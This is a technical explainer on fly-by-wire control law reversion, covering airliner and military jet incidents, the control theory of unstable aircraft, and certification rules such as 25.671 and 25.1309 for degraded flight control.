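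The primary flight computers limited the upset by comparing the main unit's acceleration readings with the backup unit's and moderating any extreme values. Boeing had kept this comparison even though development tests indicated that the main unit could not produce such values. Elsewhere, Boeing had relied on the unit's redundancy. For example, it gave 777 crews no checklist for unreliable airspeed until December 2006, because the design was supposed to prevent that situation.

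The FAA first made airlines go back to an older version of the software, in which other functions happened to suppress the error. The manufacturer then wrote a corrected version.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports these details in *Gulf Of America, GM*.

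The suspected source of the pitch-down was one of the A320's two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice based on preliminary US information, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and links it to a probable switchover between ELACs. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the flight path. JetBlue's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, records a pitch fault in ELAC 2, which mechanics replaced.

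On an A330, a pitch fault message means the monitor channel has found the elevator out of position. If the A320's message means the same, the monitoring detected the error, but only after the elevator had moved far enough to injure people.

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, although they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

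Most aircraft only needed their previous software, L103+, reinstalled, which Airbus estimated would take about three hours per aircraft, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall*. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* mentions a smaller group that needed new hardware. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320-family fleet, but fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December. Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

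The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Airbus reached this explanation after simulator tests led it to rule out the other scenarios it had considered. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, written by space-weather specialists at the Royal Observatory of Belgium, notes that no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than radiation from the Sun.

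Aircraft computers normally protect against such errors, for example with check codes or three stored copies of critical data. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor guesses that L104 introduced new critical data without protecting it. Neither Airbus nor the investigators have confirmed this.

The NTSB has established that the aircraft pitched down and people were hurt. Its investigators attended an examination of the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, and it reports Airbus's preliminary view that the software design may have contributed. It has not determined the cause, confirmed that a particle struck the computer, or explained how an error could have got past the monitor channel.

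EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that, at worst, the fault could move the elevator enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines may now also install approved ELACs other than the L103+ version.

### Reverting too soon or too late

If the computers reject data too readily, a brief disagreement can remove a healthy source for the rest of the flight, and another disagreement can remove stall protection. If they wait too long, false data can move the control surfaces. On Qantas 72, about 0.4 seconds of false data was enough to cause the first pitch-down, while the rejection timer was set to one second. A shorter timer might have removed the faulty unit at the first spike, but it would also have removed healthy units more often.

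The A330's designers tried to avoid this choice by having the computers stop using a doubtful angle-of-attack value immediately but wait a second before rejecting its source. This worked for a single spike and for a lasting error. It failed on Qantas 72 because, after holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, the computers did not check the next value they used.

The best delay also depends on the aircraft's height. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection waits two seconds before acting. The computers would reject the source of a spike before it lasted long enough to trigger the protection, so a series of short spikes could not make the protection push the nose down near the ground. The delay also slows the response to a genuine stall.

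No choice of timer would have helped Lufthansa 1829, because the two frozen vanes agreed with each other. Their readings stayed constant while the aircraft's speed changed, which suggested a problem, but the computers compared the vanes only with one another. Comparing them with an estimate from other sensors could have exposed the fault.

Alternate law was safer than normal law on that flight, but nothing triggered the computers to select it, so the crew had to force the reversion. Airbus now gives pilots a procedure for doing this. After the Malaysia Airlines upset, Boeing likewise added information to its 777 training manual on disconnecting the primary flight computers.

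## What if the aircraft cannot be flown without its computers?

Reverting to direct law helps only if a pilot can fly the aircraft in that mode. A pilot can fly an A330 in direct law, but not some fighters, because their designers gave up natural stability in pitch, an approach called relaxed static stability. The pilot would have to stabilise such an aircraft by hand, and on the most unstable designs no pilot could count on reacting quickly enough.

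### Why designers give up stability

The stability of a conventional aircraft adds drag, because the tail pushes down and the wing has to support that force as well as the aircraft's weight. According to a NASA fact sheet, avoiding this drag was the reason for the instability of the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. The point where the lift acts also moves back as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft balanced for efficient supersonic flight may be unstable at lower speeds.

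Designers also choose instability for agility. A stable aircraft resists changes in its angle of attack, while an unstable one needs only a small control movement to start pitching. But Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, point out that most of the control power is then used to stop the motion. The X-29's designers did not fully trust their early mathematical models, so they limited how sharply the aircraft could pitch, and its pilots found it sluggish. Engineers could retune it for agility only after flight tests had confirmed the models.

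Static margin, a measure of an aircraft's stability, is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the point where stability would be neutral, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. A negative margin means the aircraft is unstable. In *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, Gera (1986) gives margins of −8% for an experimental version of the F-16 and nearly −40% for the X-29, and compares the X-29 to a weather vane turned backwards.

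### How quickly would a pilot have to react?

Suppose a gust raises the nose of an unstable aircraft slightly. If nobody corrects it, the deviation x grows as

x(t) = x₀ e^(at)

where x₀ is the initial deviation and a is the growth rate. The deviation doubles every ln 2 / a seconds, or about 0.69 / a.

Now add a controller that pushes back in proportion to the deviation but sees it τ seconds late. With k as the strength of the correction, the rate of change of x is

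x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ)

For a slow motion, the delayed value x(t − τ) is roughly x(t) − τ x′(t). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(1 − kτ) x′(t) = −(k − a) x(t)

The deviation shrinks if k is greater than a and kτ is less than 1. In other words, the correction has to be strong enough to beat the instability, but not so strong that it overshoots because of the delay. Both conditions can hold only if

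a × τ < 1

The exact equation allows a somewhat larger k, but it gives the same limit on a × τ.

Gera gives a doubling time of 0.14 seconds for the X-29 in its worst flight condition. The table compares the X-29 with an aircraft whose doubling time is six seconds, the shortest that a long-standing US military specification allows for certain slow divergences in a badly degraded aircraft.

| | X-29, worst condition | Six-second aircraft |
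|---|---|---|
| Growth rate a | 4.95 per second | 0.116 per second |
| Longest delay that can stabilise it, 1/a | 0.20 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| a × τ for a delay of 0.2 seconds | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Growth in one second without correction | 141 times | 1.12 times |

In the 1960s, Henry Jex and colleagues devised a laboratory test of how short a person's delay in responding can be. The operator uses a stick to keep a marker centred on a screen while the growth rate of the marker's error slowly rises. Trained operators typically lose control at around 5 to 7 per second, which implies a delay of about 0.14 to 0.2 seconds.

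On those figures, an X-29 pilot would be close to the limit even without any delay in the aircraft. The slowest part of the X-29's actuators adds roughly 0.05 seconds of delay, which brings a × τ to between 0.9 and 1.2. A pilot who also responds to how fast the nose is moving can do slightly better than this simple model predicts. But the laboratory operators were concentrating on a single task and knew what to expect. If the computers failed and the pilot took one second to respond, a deviation of 0.1° would grow to about 14°.

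In the aircraft whose deviations double every six seconds, by contrast, a pilot who reacts three seconds late has an a × τ of only 0.35, and the deviation grows by 41% in those three seconds. Flying it would be tiring, because the pilot could never leave it alone for long, but it would be possible.

### The computers have thin margins too

The X-29's computers ran their control laws 40 times a second, so they could react much faster than a person, but the aircraft's instability still limited how well they could control it. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) explains why, building on a lecture by the control engineer Gunter Stein.

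A feedback controller shrinks disturbances at some frequencies and magnifies them at others. Sensitivity, S, is the factor by which it does so at each frequency ω. For an aircraft with one unstable motion of growth rate a,

∫ ln|S| dω = πa

taken over all frequencies from zero up. For a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero, so the shrinking and the magnifying balance. An unstable aircraft always has more magnification than shrinking, and the excess grows with a. Actuators cannot follow very fast commands, so the controller has to fit this excess into a limited band of frequencies.

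Stein estimated the resulting peak as

peak sensitivity = exp[(πa + Ω₁) / Ωₐ]

Ω₁ is the highest frequency at which the controller performs well, and Ωₐ is the highest at which the hardware can still control the aircraft as intended. The X-29's design values of 6 for a, 3 for Ω₁ and 40 for Ωₐ give a peak of about 1.7. If a were zero, the peak would be 1.08.

A high peak leaves less room for error. One measure of that room is phase margin, the extra lag a control loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. The usual military requirement is 45°, but a peak of 1.7 guarantees only 34°. Grauer found 35° in detailed models of the X-29 in its most unstable condition. According to Stein, design teams had argued for years over which of them was making a mistake, but the instability itself caused the shortfall.

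Grauer considers Stein's formula useful for understanding the problem but too imprecise for designing an aircraft. His other example is NASA's X-59, built for quieter supersonic flight. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a doubling time of about 0.22 seconds at worst. But its control laws were not much easier to design, because its structure begins to flex at lower frequencies, which narrows the frequency band available to the controller.

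### What replaces the pilot as a fallback

Because the pilot cannot stabilise the aircraft manually, designers try to make sure that a working computer is always available to do it. The first F-16s had four parallel channels of analogue electronics and no mechanical backup. Later F-16s have a four-channel digital system, with separate backup software in case a fault in the main program affects every channel. The F-35 also has redundant flight computers and no mechanical backup.

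The X-29 had three digital computers, each with an analogue backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two kept working. If a second failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue system, which could still work after losing one of its three computers. An error in the digital software could not spread to the analogue circuits.

The analogue mode was simpler than the digital one, but it still had to stabilise the aircraft. In pitch it used only the rate at which the nose was rising or falling, whereas the digital mode also used acceleration. This simplification reduced the stability margin in the most unstable condition. In Grauer's models, the digital mode would have stayed stable until the control surfaces lost about 54% of their expected effect, and the analogue mode only until they lost about 39%.

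Loss of air data requires a different fallback. A control law multiplies the motion it measures by a number, called a gain, to set how far the surfaces move, and the right gain depends on airspeed. If airspeed data becomes unreliable, a fixed-gain mode can use preset gains instead. The F-16 has one preset for flight with the landing gear up and another for flight with it down. The aircraft handles less well at speeds far from the one a preset was chosen for, but the computers continue to stabilise it.

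A single set of constant gains may not be enough for a very unstable aircraft. The X-29's designers wanted constant gains in the analogue mode, but simulations showed that they would not work across the whole flight envelope. The aircraft first flew with constant gains in a restricted envelope, and a redesigned system replaced them in late 1985.

If all of this fails, the crew can eject.

### The X-31

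In the crashes described here, the flight control computers were still running, but they were using false measurements or commanding the control surfaces to move faster than the surfaces could.

The X-31 was an experimental American-German jet built to manoeuvre at angles of attack far beyond the normal stall. Its four flight control computers received air data from two air data computers, but both took their pressure readings from a single probe on the nose. NASA's *Flying Beyond the Stall* reports that the probe iced up on 19 January 1995, during the aircraft's last scheduled data flight.

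The project had replaced the original heated probe with a type better suited to high angles of attack. Engineers used an unheated version rather than wait for a heated one, because the air at Edwards Air Force Base in California is usually dry. But the heater switch in the cockpit kept its label, and four of the five active X-31 pilots believed it still worked.

The air was unusually moist that day, and the pilot, Karl Lang, turned on the heater switch. An engineer in the control room remarked that the heater was not connected, but nobody passed this on at once. Lang then read out an airspeed of 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20°. At that angle, the X-31 should have been flying at about 135 to 140 knots. Neither Lang nor the control room acted on the mismatch. The pilot of the accompanying aircraft could have checked the speed but did not hear the remark, because the team had switched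 off a noisy radio relay.

As the X-31 descended, more ice built up and the indicated speed fell to between 48 and 100 knots, while the actual speed was about 170 knots. The computers raised the gains to suit the false speed. If the effect of the control surfaces grows with the square of airspeed, gains set for 100 knots would be about 2.9 times too strong at 170, and gains set for 48 knots about 12.5 times too strong. Military control systems are typically required to tolerate a gain error of a factor of two.

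The aircraft pitched up violently. Lang pushed the stick fully forward, without success, and ejected ten seconds after the first warning tone. He descended fast under his parachute and was injured on landing. As the empty aircraft fell, the ice melted, the gains returned to suitable values and the aircraft steadied before it hit the ground.

The X-31 had a fixed-gain mode for this kind of failure, called R3. It could control the aircraft from 450 knots down to landing, and pilots had landed uneventfully in it after earlier air data faults. However, the computers never selected it themselves. If they detected a fault, they sounded a tone and flashed a light, and the pilot had to lift a guard and press a button to select it. The only air data fault they could detect was a disagreement between the two air data computers, which in this case were receiving the same wrong pressure.

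Merlin notes in *Lessons of History* that Lang could have selected R3 at any time before losing control. Merlin lists "automation bias" and reliance on the system's own warnings among the causes. The team's habits probably contributed too. X-29 pilots had often flown in their backup modes, but X-31 pilots had not, and they normally discussed a reversion with the control room first. Simulations had shown that false airspeed data could destroy the aircraft, but the project had done nothing about it. Its safety analysts had assumed that such a failure would be obvious to the pilot, as it would be if a bird broke off the probe.

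### The B-2 and the F-35

The B-2 bomber is a flying wing with no tail. Air Combat Command's *B-2 crashes at Andersen* (2008) reports that one crashed on take-off from Guam on 23 February 2008. Moisture had got into three of its 24 air data sensors. These disagreed with the other 21, so the aircraft's computers indicated that a recalibration was needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

According to *The Unknown Known*, a NASA safety briefing (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), technicians then recalibrated the three sensors while they were still wet, and the error message disappeared. Shortly before take-off, the crew turned on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required. The sensors dried out, which made the new calibration wrong. Some technicians had known since 2006 that they should run the heaters before calibrating, but the official procedure had never included this step.

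A caution light came on during the take-off run and went out after several seconds. The display showed a speed above the crew's 100-knot decision speed, so they continued, not knowing that they were 12 knots slower than displayed. Just after lift-off, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack and pitched the nose up 30°. The heavy aircraft was too slow and too low to recover. Both pilots ejected when a wingtip touched the ground.

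Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, told reporters that "the aircraft actually performed as it was designed", the Honolulu Advertiser reported. A backup computer running the same laws on the same data would have made the same mistake. The comparison between sensors had detected a disagreement caused by moisture, but the recalibration removed the disagreement and left the moisture in place.

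Newer systems are still vulnerable to bad air data. On 19 October 2022, an F-35A approaching Hill Air Force Base in Utah flew through the wake of the aircraft ahead. Air Combat Command said the disturbed air led to errors in the F-35A's air data system. The Standard-Examiner's *Turbulence set off chain of events leading to last year's F-35A crash* (2023) reports that investigators found the pilot had no opportunity to regain control, but also faulted the pilot for not leaving more space behind the other aircraft. The pilot ejected with minor injuries.

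### The Gripen

The Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is also unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds. The first prototype crashed while landing at Linköping in February 1989, after a growing pitch oscillation. Saab revised the control laws, but in August 1993 a production Gripen went out of control during a display over central Stockholm. Test pilot Lars Rådeström was flying both times. He broke an arm in the first crash and ejected from the second aircraft, which came down without killing anyone.

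Both were cases of pilot-induced oscillation, in which the aircraft responds so late that the pilot's corrections add to the motion they are meant to stop. In the Gripen, much of the extra delay came from the limited speed of the control surfaces. The pilot and the stabilising computers command the same surfaces, so if the pilot moves the stick far and fast, the surfaces may already be moving at full speed and unable to move any faster to stabilise the aircraft.

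Suppose the combined command swings a surface 20° each way once a second, but the surface can move at no more than 60° per second. It reaches only 15° each way and runs about 0.12 seconds behind the command, which is nearly as long as a good pilot's own delay. This lag appears only when the pilot makes large movements, so a control system can have adequate margins in gentle flight and lose them during an abrupt manoeuvre.

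No sensor or computer had failed, so nothing triggered a reversion. Direct law would not have helped, because it would have removed the stabilisation altogether. Saab's remedy after the second crash included a filter that reduces the lag when the control surfaces reach their maximum speed.

### Why airliners are different

Airliner designers take only a small part of the saving that relaxed stability offers. The A330, for example, can pump fuel into its tail in cruise to move the centre of gravity back and reduce drag, but it stays within a range where pilots can still fly in direct law. Conventional aircraft may have some unstable motions, such as a slow drift into a turn, but these often take 20 seconds or more to double in size, and pilots correct them routinely.

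Airline passengers cannot eject, so an airliner needs a fallback that lets the crew land. An aircraft that stays flyable also gives the crew time to work out what has gone wrong. The pilots of Lufthansa 1829 held their aircraft level against false nose-down commands for the roughly 55 minutes it took to find a remedy.

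## What must a degraded aircraft still be able to do to be certified?

After a failure, an airliner must still be capable of "continued safe flight and landing" without requiring exceptional skill or strength from its pilots. The US requirements are in Part 25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, and the European ones are in EASA's CS-25, which has the same paragraph numbers and mostly the same wording. Reversion falls mainly under 25.671 (flight control systems), 25.672 (systems that improve an aircraft's stability), and 25.1309 (systems in general).

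The FAA rewrote 25.671 and 25.1309 in 2024, largely to match changes EASA had already made. The new text applies to manufacturers seeking certification, so the A330s and 777s now in service hold certificates granted under older versions.

### The rules for flight controls

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the current section 25.671, which requires a manufacturer to show, by analysis, test or both, that the aircraft can keep flying and land safely after any single failure in the flight control system. The same applies to any combination of failures, unless the manufacturer can prove the combination extremely improbable. Probable malfunctions must have no more than minor effects, and the pilot must be able to counteract them readily.

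A separate rule covers jams because manufacturers have no practical way to calculate how likely they are. The manufacturer must assume that a control surface or pilot control can jam at any position it normally reaches. After a jam, the combined probability of further failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The rule exempts only jams that occur just before touchdown, provided the designers have minimised the risk. Airbus asked for a similar exemption for take-off, but the FAA refused because practical design solutions exist.

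The aircraft must also remain controllable with all its engines out, and the pilot must be able to land it and stop, or ditch it. A double engine failure puts an A330 in alternate 2 law, which must therefore be good enough for a landing without power.

Some of the 2024 additions address fly-by-wire. The flight control system must not hinder recovery from any attitude, which is the purpose of Airbus's abnormal-attitude law. The aircraft must indicate when the pilot's control nears the limit of what it can command, because the pilot can no longer feel the surface through a cable. It must also alert the crew to a significant change of mode.

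The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970), paragraph 25.672, is older than any fly-by-wire airliner. It applies wherever an aircraft needs an automatic system to meet the handling rules. The pilot must get a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if it went unnoticed, and must be able to counter a failure at first by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way. After any single failure, the aircraft must be safely controllable at whatever approved speed and altitude is worst for that failure.

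The same paragraph requires the aircraft to meet the full controllability and manoeuvrability requirements after the failure, but only within a "practical operational flight envelope" described in its flight manual. Its trim, stability and stall behaviour may get worse, as long as it can still fly on and land safely. Without such an allowance, the aircraft would have to handle as well in a degraded control law as in the normal one.

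### The worse the effect, the rarer the failure

Paragraph 25.1309 sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class. The rule states these limits in words, and the usual numerical values come from guidance.

| Class | Effect | Permitted probability | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
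| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018) applies the same figures to stall systems. An aircraft that needs an artificial stall warning may lose it no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. Some aircraft have a device that pushes the nose down at the stall. If an unwanted push could load the structure beyond what it is designed to meet in service, it may happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. If the push could load the structure beyond its ultimate strength, the limit is once in a billion flight hours.

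Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours in their lifetimes, 60 million in all. A major failure condition at its maximum allowed probability would occur about 600 times across the fleet, and a hazardous one about six times. A catastrophic one would have a 6% chance of occurring at all.

EASA's guidance bases the one-in-a-billion limit on past accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each condition to one occurrence per billion hours.

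These limits are averages over the life of a fleet, so a design can meet them even if the risk on some flights is high. Suppose an undetected fault is present on one flight in ten, and a second failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour would then destroy the aircraft. The average risk is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit, but a tenth of flights are one failure away from disaster. The 2024 rule applies to such pairs when either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. The total probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the remaining risk with one of them present must be remote. The manufacturer must also show that additional fault tolerance would be impractical.

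No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance issued with the 2024 rule, treats any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure. The two frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 could therefore count as one failure.

The same guidance distinguishes failures from errors, such as mistakes in a specification or a program. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one. Manufacturers deal with errors through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting them. That process was meant to catch errors like the one in the Malaysia Airlines 777's software, which brought a failed accelerometer back into use.

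The severity and probability of a failure also determine how strong the structure must be. Flight control computers can reduce the loads on an airframe, which may then be too weak if that function fails. Under the new 25.302, the required safety factor depends on the probability of being in the failed state, calculated as the failure rate multiplied by the average time spent in that state. A reversion that lasts until landing can therefore require a higher safety factor than an equally frequent one that clears in a minute. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted the rule to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing wanted them included, and the FAA included them.

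### Special conditions

When a design has a novel feature that the general rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft. Airbus's load-factor law needed them because it conflicts with the usual test of static stability.

Under that test, flying slower than the trimmed speed must require the pilot to pull, and flying faster must require a push. The force must change by an average of at least one pound for every six knots. When the pilot lets go in cruise, the speed must return to within 7.5% of the trimmed value. For example, an aircraft trimmed at 250 knots and slowed to 220 would have to recover to at least 231. An Airbus in normal law stays near 220 because of its automatic trim, a behavior called neutral static stability with respect to speed.

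For the A350, the FAA replaced the test with a general requirement for suitable stability in any condition normally met in service. It also required the aircraft to make the pilot adequately aware of a low-energy state, meaning low speed, low thrust and low height. The A330 has such a warning, which SKYbrary describes as a voice that calls "Speed Speed Speed" between 100 and 2,000 feet when the flaps are well extended and the pilot needs to add power.

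Alternate law loses that warning but keeps the load-factor law in pitch. This combination gives pilots little natural warning of falling speed, and the BEA criticised it after Air France 447.

The FAA used a special condition on the interaction of systems and structures for more than 20 years before making it a general rule, 25.302.

### Grading how a degraded aircraft flies

Test pilots judge whether an aircraft is "safely controllable" using a standard scale from 1, the best, to 10, which George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published in 1969. The pilot flies a defined task, such as holding a glide path within set limits, and then answers up to three questions about whether the aircraft is controllable, whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The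 answers narrow the rating to a band, and the pilot picks a number within it based on how hard they had to work to compensate for the aircraft's faults. A rating of 10 means that the pilot would lose control during some part of the task.

US military specifications instead use three Levels of handling quality. At Level 1, the aircraft is clearly adequate for its mission. At Level 2, it can still perform the mission, but with more work for the pilot or less effectiveness. At Level 3, the pilot can control it safely, but the workload is excessive or the mission is badly compromised. One specification allows failures to reduce handling to Level 2 less than once in 100 flights, and to Level 3 less than once in 10,000, within the aircraft's operational envelope. The six-second doubling time in the previous section is a Level 3 limit.

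The FAA has its own handling qualities rating method for aircraft with electronic flight controls, because it considers many of the older stability requirements unsuitable for them. Its three grades correspond to the other scales:

| FAA grade | Meaning | Cooper-Harper | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Full performance with routine effort | 1–3 | Level 1 |
| Adequate | Good enough to fly on and land, with heightened effort | 4–6 | Level 2 |
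| Controllable | Not good enough to fly on and land, but the pilot can return to a safe condition or reconfigure the aircraft | 7–8 | Level 3 |

Ratings of 9 and 10 have no place in this table. At 9, the pilot needs intense effort just to keep control.

During the 2024 rulemaking, Canada's regulator proposed adding similar language to the severity classes. A failure that required "considerable pilot compensation" for control would have counted as major, and one that required "intense" compensation would have counted as hazardous. The FAA declined because its definitions already covered crew workload and the change would have made the FAA's definitions differ from EASA's.

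### A worked example

The rating method combines three probabilities:

- Xc is the probability of the flight control failure.
- Xe is the probability of being in a given part of the flight envelope. It is 1 for the normal envelope, 10⁻³ for the operational envelope, which extends to about where warnings begin, and 10⁻⁵ for the limit envelope, which extends to the design or protection limits. With the flaps up, these end at 1.3 g, 1.6 g and 2.5 g.
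- Xa is the probability of the turbulence. It is 1 for light, 10⁻³ for moderate and 10⁻⁵ for severe.

Engineers multiply Xc by Xe. The flight condition is "probable" if the result is at least 10⁻⁵ and "improbable" if it is lower, down to 10⁻⁹. They then look up the minimum grade for that condition at each level of turbulence. They exclude any case where the product of all three probabilities is less than 10⁻⁹.

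Suppose a double air data failure puts an A330 in alternate 2 once every 10,000 flight hours, so Xc is 10⁻⁴. That rate is invented, but the other values come from the method.

| Envelope | Turbulence | Xc × Xe | Xc × Xe × Xa | Minimum grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Light | 10⁻⁴, probable | 10⁻⁴ | Satisfactory |
| Normal | Moderate | 10⁻⁴, probable | 10⁻⁷ | Adequate |
| Normal | Severe | 10⁻⁴, probable | 10⁻⁹ | Controllable |
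| Operational | Light | 10⁻⁷, improbable | 10⁻⁷ | Adequate |
| Operational | Moderate | 10⁻⁷, improbable | 10⁻¹⁰ | None; the case drops out |
| Limit | Light | 10⁻⁹, improbable | 10⁻⁹ | Controllable |

Multiplying the values treats them as independent, which they may not be. In alternate 2, the aircraft has lost protections that helped keep it inside its normal envelope. The FAA tells engineers to raise Xe when lost warnings or reduced stability make an excursion more likely. If they raised it from 10⁻³ to 1 for the operational envelope, the flight condition would become probable. The aircraft would then have to be satisfactory in that envelope in light turbulence and controllable in moderate turbulence, a case that the lower value had excluded.

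Weather can also cause the failure. Ice crystals that block airspeed probes often form near storms, so turbulence and reversion may occur together. The method has no matching adjustment for this, and engineers who treat the two as independent could dismiss a realistic combination.

Test pilots fly the selected cases as set tasks. They might let go of the controls at 40° of bank to see what the aircraft does, or fly an instrument approach to a precise touchdown. Researchers are still studying how such tests relate to the rules. *An Approach to Fly-by-Wire Handling Qualities Testing* (Jones, Shubert and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, aims to connect the tools used in development with civil certification requirements.

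A good rating shows that a pilot who is ready for a task can fly the degraded aircraft, but an airline crew must first notice that something has failed and identify what it is.

### What certification assumes about the pilot

A failure that is harmless if the pilot corrects it at once may otherwise be catastrophic, so the manufacturer has to assume how the pilot will respond before it can assign a severity. Two Boeing 737 MAX crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

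In the 737 MAX, cables link the column to the hydraulic units that move the elevator, so pitch control is not fly-by-wire. But the aircraft had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the column forces too light at high angles of attack. When the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand, MCAS compensated by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down. It used one angle-of-attack vane at a time. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at about 0.27° per second. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, it started again five seconds after the pilot released them.

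Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, pull back on the column, trim out the force and, if the problem continued, follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure, which cuts power to the trim motor. The classification allowed the event once in 100,000 flight hours and allowed a single failure to cause it. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, the event would have been classed as catastrophic. The permitted rate would then have been 10,000 times lower, and the design could not have let one faulty vane trigger the event.

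On 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, unlike the Lion Air crew, cut power to the trim motor, but they could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

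The NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses in a September 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had tested those responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false angle-of-attack reading that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, that reading also caused a continuous stall warning, which shook the column, and alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, so the crews had to find the cause among several symptoms, which Boeing's test pilots had not had to do.

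According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At its normal rate, MCAS moves the stabiliser about 1.1° in four seconds and the full 2.5° in just over nine.

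The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the MAX assessments that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, considering every alert and indication the crew might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted the same review for other US-certified airliners. It also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for diagnostic tools to help crews see which failure matters most.

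The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and does not operate if they disagree. It activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the column. With these changes, the design depends less on pilots diagnosing a failure promptly.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act a month later. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA cites section 115 of the act when discussing clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times to them. The guidance also responds to a recommendation the NTSB made in 2014, before the MAX was certified. The board had asked for written guidance to ensure that manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology.

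The revised 25.1309 requires aircraft to give crews the information they need to act "in a timely manner" and to be designed to minimise crew errors. It sets no response time, so a manufacturer must choose and justify one. Industry is working on ways to predict crew errors before an aircraft enters service. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, went to the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities four months after the FAA published its rule.

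## How does the crew learn which law is active?

Because an A330 pilot may not feel the change to alternate law, the crew learns of it mainly from screens, lights and sounds.

### Symbols, messages and chimes

In normal law, pairs of short green dashes on each Airbus pilot's main flight display mark the limits of pitch and bank. When the aircraft loses those limits, amber crosses replace the dashes. A second screen shows the failure message and the corresponding procedure.

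| Change | What the crew sees | What the crew hears |
|---|---|---|
| A330 to alternate law | Amber crosses, "ALTN LAW" and "PROT LOST", caution light | Single chime |
| A330 to direct law | Amber crosses, "DIRECT LAW" and "PROT LOST", "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" in amber, caution light | Single chime |
| A330 to mechanical backup | "MAN PITCH TRIM ONLY" in red | Depends on what still has power |
| 777 to secondary mode | "FLIGHT CONTROL MODE", caution light | Beeper |
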